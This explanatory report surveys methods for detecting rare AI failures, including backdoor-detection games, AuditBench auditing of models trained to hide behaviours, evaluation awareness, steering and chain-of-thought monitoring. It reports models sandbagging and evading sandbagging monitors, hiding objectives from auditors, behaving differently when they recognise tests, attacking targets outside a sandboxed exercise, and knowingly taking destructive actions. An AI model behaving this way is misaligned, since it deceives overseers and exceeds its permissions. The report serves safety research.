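The defender's winning strategy is to train new functions on separate random samples of the suspect function's answers, then have them vote on the input being checked. If the majority answer differs from the suspect function's, the defender reports a backdoor. Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough that it probably misses every input on which f and f* disagree. With a VC dimension of one million and an ε of one in a billion, each sample has 200 million inputs, and the proof gives the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning. Unlike random testing, this defence gets easier as triggers become rarer.

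The learning method in the proof takes exponential time. For defenders with realistic limits, the results depend on the class of functions. "Efficient" here means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Functions | Can an efficient defender win reliably? |
|---|---|
| Any class that can be learned efficiently from examples | Yes, if ε is small enough |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in about the time needed to run the tree once |
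| Logical circuits of moderate size | No, under cryptographic assumptions |
| Logical circuits of moderate size and small depth | Unknown |

The defence for decision trees uses the tree's structure instead of samples. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and ε is one in a billion. If the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on at least a 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ fraction of inputs, so a + b must be at least 30. A random input has at most a 3% chance of reaching depth 15 or more in the original tree. The trigger therefore nearly always reaches depth 16 or more in the backdoored tree, and the defender can flag any input that goes that deep.

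Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the function reached its answer. They find mechanistic defences more promising for deceptive alignment than retraining, since a newly trained model could be deceptive in the same way. The game also differs from deceptive alignment because its trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. The voting defence works by resampling inputs to avoid a randomly chosen trigger. There are few examples of mechanistic defences so far, and Read's formula shows that a simple one can fail.

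### What obfuscation rules out

The negative result for circuits assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation scrambles a program so that no efficient observer can tell it from a scrambled version of any other program of the same size that always gives the same outputs. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build it from well-studied cryptographic assumptions. If it exists, and if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a circuit so well that an efficient defender does almost no better than guessing, even when it has the trigger.

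A developer who wants a bound before release has an even harder task, because there is no particular input to examine. Researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient inspection of the finished weights. This also limits proofs of safety, because a sound verifier never clears a backdoored model. If it can't tell that model from a clean one, it can almost never clear the clean one either.

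These worst-case results show that no efficient method works on every network. They leave open whether ordinary training produces networks on which every method fails. ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuits in its proof, but it considers informal obfuscation much more plausible, since researchers already can't read most trained networks. It also points out that averaging a model's answers over randomly altered inputs, much as in randomised smoothing, can neutralise some backdoors that inspection can't detect, provided the clean model is smooth enough.

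Proving a bound on the failure rate also requires more than finding a backdoor, because a developer has to account for every part of the network or assume the worst about the rest. Assuming the worst made the bounds in compact proofs loose, even for models with a single layer.

### Watching training

ARC replies that an overseer may not need to decode the finished weights. In its proof about circuits, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. A model's developer has information that an outside inspector lacks, including the training data and every intermediate version of the weights. ARC's explaining algorithm is meant to use this information to record structure as training adds it. Winer writes that ARC considers monitoring training this way necessary for probes that can withstand an adversary.

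So far this is only a plan. ARC suggests a version of the game in which the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation, but it hasn't shown that the defender would win. It says only that information about training can "perhaps" make detection feasible in the worst case. It also proposes versions that would limit how much computation the attacker can use, require the original function to come from training on a dataset, or let the attacker choose a trigger that meets some condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

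A training record is also harder to use than a secret key, which is short and immediately useful. The record consists of a very large number of small changes to billions of weights, and an overseer who can't tell what a change does when it happens gains little from having saved it. The explaining algorithm would have to interpret changes as they happen, and ARC has no worked example of this on a non-trivial learned network. The approach also doesn't help anyone who downloads a finished model without its training history.

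### Specifying the failure and the inputs

Even a perfect verifier can only prove a precise statement. In the compact-proof experiment, a failure was any answer other than the largest number, and the researchers could list every input. For a language model, a proof would usually be about the label that the catastrophe detector C assigns, so it would cover only the harms that C detects.

ARC would accept a slow and impractical definition of good behaviour as long as it was mathematically precise, but it doesn't have one. Winer calls finding one the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. He thinks ARC's tools, if they work, could train a model to defer either to its user's future judgement or to an idealised version of that judgement. Either way, the definition would have to distinguish making the world better from persuading the user that it is better.

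The range of inputs is just as hard to specify. A bound on tail probability under one distribution can carry over to another if no input becomes much more likely. If every input is at most 1,000 times as likely in deployment as in the distribution used for the proof, a bound of one in a billion becomes one in a million. But an attacker who knows a trigger can break that condition by including it in every message.

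A proof that covered every possible input would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to choose the property carefully. A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so with unrestricted sampling it has some chance of producing any harmful text in response to any prompt. The
claim that it never produces harmful text is then false even for a safe model. The developer would instead have to prove that the chance of harmful text stays below some limit for every prompt, which would also be false until training had removed the jailbreaks that often succeed.

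## Audits that use a model's internals

Nobody can yet prove a limit on how often a large language model will fail, so developers have to judge its safety from partial evidence. Some of that evidence comes from alignment audits, in which investigators look for hidden or unintended behaviour without knowing what it is. They can only talk to the model, or they can also examine its activations. Comparing the two approaches shows whether examining activations helps investigators find behaviour they would miss by prompting alone.

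Such a comparison can be scored only if somebody knows the right answer. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it. Other investigators then try to identify the behaviour.

### From human teams to AI auditors

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with a model they had trained to conceal its objective, which was reward hacking. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Auditors can therefore uncover an objective that a model conceals, but the number of successful teams doesn't show how much examining the model's internals helped.

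A second game that year, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, used models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Black-box access wasn't enough to identify these models, but it doesn't follow that looking inside them would have been enough.

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore gave Marks's model to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. Results from one model may not hold for others, so AuditBench extends the comparison to 56 models.

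### How AuditBench works

The AuditBench models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, trained to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in many replies, while others appear only in certain contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and responds normally to everyone else. Another inserts coded messages about AI welfare into its output only when the context suggests that it is writing training data for other models.

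Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. The first used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The resulting models often confessed when asked directly, so the team built an automated attacker to extract confessions and trained the models to resist it. The weaker form of this training taught them to imitate transcripts with the confessions edited out. The stronger form also penalised the original confessions. Combining each planting method with each form of training gave four versions of each behaviour.

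The auditor is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always set the target's instructions and chat with it, and in most runs it has one extra tool. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups.

Four of the extra tools need no access to activations:

- **Prefilling** lets the agent write the start of the target's reply.
- **User sampling** makes the target write the next user's message instead of its own.
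- **Text completion** has the target continue a plain text outside the chat format.
- **Petri**, an existing auditing program, supplies 50 test conversations and their summaries.

Each of the first three also has a stronger version, in which a helper model writes a varied batch of prompts and returns all the target's outputs.

There are five white-box tools. One lists the sparse autoencoder features active when the target processes a set of generic questions. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network directly into token predictions. The activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. The last two tools add steering vectors, one meant to make the target more honest and one derived from prompts that draw out confessions.

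After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent lists ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if another model judges that any of them matches the planted behaviour. This standard is lenient because a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten was right. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

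### Where internals helped and where prompting did better

The table gives some of the overall success rates.

| Extra tool | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Petri's test conversations | No | 30.9% |
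| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work by prompting, and steering towards honesty made the agent perform worse. Differences of a few points between tools mean little, because the 896 runs behind each figure cover only 14 behaviours, and results for the same behaviour tend to be alike. With chat alone, for example, the agent identified the behaviour in 60 of 64 runs when the model cared strongly about animal welfare, but in only 17 of 64 when the model deferred to users even when they were wrong.

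White-box tools helped with only one of the four kinds of training. The next table compares the tools' average success rate with that of chat alone.

| How the team planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Within one point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

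In the last group, no tool, including the prompting tools, beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate across all the set-ups was 22.2%. A developer who tested tools only on the first group, where the average was 51.3%, would have been far too confident.

Internals did sometimes reveal behaviour that conversation missed. One document-trained model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight with sparse autoencoder features, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and in 14 with activation oracles. But internals weren't necessary, since the agent succeeded in 15 runs with prefilling and 15 with text completion, each used with a helper model.

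None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. User sampling with a helper model found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. In user sampling, the target model writes the user's side of the conversation. Here it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the target treated people from different companies. Like Microsoft's backdoor scanner, this method relies on a model's tendency to reproduce its training data.

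### Why the white-box tools did not help more

The agent often failed to turn a clue into the right question. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming contests in this model, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating.

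Some tools also misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have. Steering can produce such artefacts, and the agent used its limited budget investigating them. Petri, which has no access to internals, caused a similar problem because the agent pursued hypotheses from Petri's summaries, such as self-preservation, instead of exploring for itself.

The comparison doesn't settle how useful internals could be. The three best tools had a helper model to generate varied prompts, and without it they did no better than chat. The autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle had no helper and used activations from the same 50 generic questions, which may show no trace of a behaviour that appears only in a particular context. A fairer test would let a helper model choose the inputs for both kinds of tool. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a more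 capable agent might also make better use of the same evidence.

Other work has found internals more useful. Julian Minder and colleagues gave a language-model agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). The agent identified the subject of that data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But the method requires the earlier version of the model, and an auditor who knows the subject of the data may still not know what behaviour the training produced.

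AuditBench also tests an easier task than finding a very rare failure. Its behaviours appear under broad conditions, such as a policy discussion, that an auditor might reach in an ordinary conversation, and none depends on a secret string or a cryptographic check. The success rates therefore measure how well an agent recognises a tendency, and they can't be converted into a tail probability.

### Planted and natural behaviours

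Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in training. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small part of a model's internal representations, and Minder's group found that researchers can easily interpret the change. A behaviour that develops gradually, through many kinds of training, might be spread across representations that the model also uses for ordinary tasks.

Some of the behaviours were planted using documents that described them explicitly, so text completion could bring out the descriptions those models had learned. Text completion with a helper model succeeded on 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and on 82.6% of audits of those with the stronger training. However, a tendency that a model picked up by trial and error in reinforcement learning may not be described anywhere in the training data.

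Planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural faults in one respect. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist auditors, whereas a natural fault may appear openly because nothing has taught the model to hide it. Whether planted behaviours are harder to find overall depends on the fault. The planted models are probably a better guide to deliberate concealment than to faults a model doesn't hide, but nobody has a set of naturally deceptive models to check this against.

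Even if these detection rates are taken at face value, an audit that finds nothing is only limited evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never gives false positives. If the audit detects 58% of hidden behaviours and finds nothing in this model, the chance falls to 4.5%. At the 22.2% average detection rate for the hardest group, it falls only to 8%.

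### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

A clean audit is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test and behaved well for that reason. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". Asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test is a poor way to measure this ability, because the question itself suggests a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) instead proposes applying linear probes to the model's activations, and tries this on Llama 3.3 70B.

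Frontier models often mention tests in their chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this high awareness and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic likewise found that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed significantly more awareness of being evaluated than the company's earlier models did.

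A chain of thought contains only what the model writes down. The technology site remio reports that Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, including cases where the model wrote nothing about a test. Anthropic used tools that translate activations into words. If the figure is right, counting only written remarks would have badly understated the model's test awareness. But these translations can be wrong, and deciding that an activation pattern means "this is a test" takes more judgement than finding the word "test" in a transcript.

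### Steering against test awareness

Developers can use steering to check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. They find the activations associated with suspecting a test, suppress them, and rerun the evaluation. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. Unlike an unsupervised search for steering vectors, this method requires developers to identify the concept first.

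Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 to suppress its awareness of being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, quotes the main finding that this led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from whoever sets up the model. The steering had limited effects on other evaluations. It also made the model write less about being tested, but seems to have had little effect on its unspoken awareness.

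Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, which would mean the ordinary results were too optimistic. Alternatively, the activations that represent a request as a possible test may be part of how the model detects misuse. They would then also appear with real users, and suppressing them would disable a useful safeguard. thezvi suggests that telling these explanations apart shouldn't be very difficult. One approach would be to check whether the same activations appear when real users attempt misuse.

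Steering may also disturb the model in ways unrelated to tests. Comparing its effects with those of same-sized vectors for unrelated concepts would help rule this out. The small effect on the other evaluations isn't strong reassurance, because the model may still represent the situation as a test, without this appearing in its output, and behave accordingly.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how far this influenced its actions. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result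 would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI is running follow-up experiments. One way to investigate would be to suppress the activations associated with recognising a simulation and count the attacks again, provided that this didn't also make Astra worse at following instructions.

### Inspecting a model while it misbehaves

A model's internals can also help developers interpret misbehaviour they have already seen. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic examined its internals during these episodes and concluded that the model is aware at the time that it is transgressing. From the output alone, these actions might have looked like honest mistakes. This finding bears on Christiano's distinction between a confused system and one that competently does something wrong, which call for different remedies.

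The actions were visible without the inspection, though, so it didn't discover the failure. The inspection also depends on how Anthropic interprets the activations. A model could represent an action as breaking a rule because it is reasoning about the rule, without having set out to break it.

Anthropic has also used internals to look for misbehaviour. For Mythos Preview, it trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card, lists "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion" among the learned features. *Section 4b*, a companion summary, describes an automated program that sampled transcripts during the later stages of training and screened them using features for deception, reward hacking, test awareness and distress.

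This method is closer to a probe than to the mechanistic anomaly detection that ARC envisions. It can therefore miss behaviour that nobody anticipated, and it covers only situations that arise in training. However, it can flag suspicious transcripts whose text looks ordinary, which leaves human reviewers with far fewer to read. Anthropic also used autoencoder features in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, along with activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output.

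### GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought

OpenAI measured Astra's test awareness from its chain of thought. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce the next step in a simulated environment. Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. The rate in the original tasks, which a mix of models had carried out, was 0.76%.

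An automated monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. When OpenAI left out the cases where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain the improvement, but it can't rule out an effect of awareness that the model didn't state.

The monitor found no case of the most severe kind, behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/N rule, finding none in 54,218 independent tasks implies a rate below about one in 18,000, with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for similar tasks and for plans that the monitor would detect. OpenAI warns that the results are a better guide to risk inside the company than to risk among the public.

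Reading the chain of thought is also becoming less reliable. OpenAI asked its models to control the form of their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide incriminating parts of it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, the model could evade even monitors built to detect sandbagging.

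OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. But Astra can do more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. OpenAI is therefore investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations.

### Which methods have reached frontier models

The table sets the main methods for dealing with rare failures against public reports of their use on frontier models.

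| Method | Reported use on a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training with complete prompts | GPT-6 Astra, against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files |
| Steering against a known concept | Claude Opus 4.6, against test awareness |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | None known |
| Unsupervised search for steering vectors | None known |
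| Detecting unusual mechanisms without naming them first | None known |
| Estimating failure rates from activations or weights | None known |
| Proving an upper limit on the failure rate | None known |

Methods listed as "None known" may still be in use, since developers don't publish everything they try and a company might have good reasons to keep a detector secret. Still, the methods with reported uses all need someone to supply an attack or a concept to look for. Methods designed for unanticipated failures have been demonstrated mainly on much smaller models.

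OpenAI used the oldest of these methods on Astra, training it against an automated attacker. On an internal test, the model resisted hidden instructions in 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23%, which cut failures by a factor of about 18. On a harder outside benchmark that allowed 15 attempts per scenario, attackers still succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for Sol.

### The weight of internal evidence in safety cases

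*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers began to adopt them. A safety case lets readers see which evidence supports each conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this kind of structure. One of its main claims is that undetected, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with its earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training the current models received, and its alignment assessment. The evidence from internals is part of the assessment, which also includes a great deal of behavioural testing.

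Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument separately, and "very unlikely" based on all four together. Combining the arguments is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But if models have been recognising tests for several generations, both the past experience and the current assessment could be misleading. White-box evidence would be most valuable here if it could show that the tests work even on a model that recognises them. The steering result for Opus 4.6 is a modest step in that direction.

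Anthropic separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the category closest to a rare, triggered failure. It argues that the expected harm from such misalignment is low and that safeguards, including monitoring, isolated computing environments and code reviews, are likely to prevent a catastrophe. It lists as limitations that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

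Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the overall assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because behaviour observed in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had increased the company's uncertainty. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low".

The most prominent evidence for Opus 5.5 is also behavioural. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) emphasises that the model had the best score so far on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios, which the company calls its most comprehensive alignment test. Outside evaluators may have less access to a model than its developer does. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the model's capabilities through an ordinary programming interface over ten business days, and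 its summary did not assess alignment.

OpenAI justified releasing Astra mainly by the model's better behaviour in alignment evaluations, with monitoring as an extra layer of protection. Six days after the release, it revised the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI also said it would not let monitoring get worse beyond some unspecified limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It named activation monitoring as one possible replacement for reading the chain of thought.
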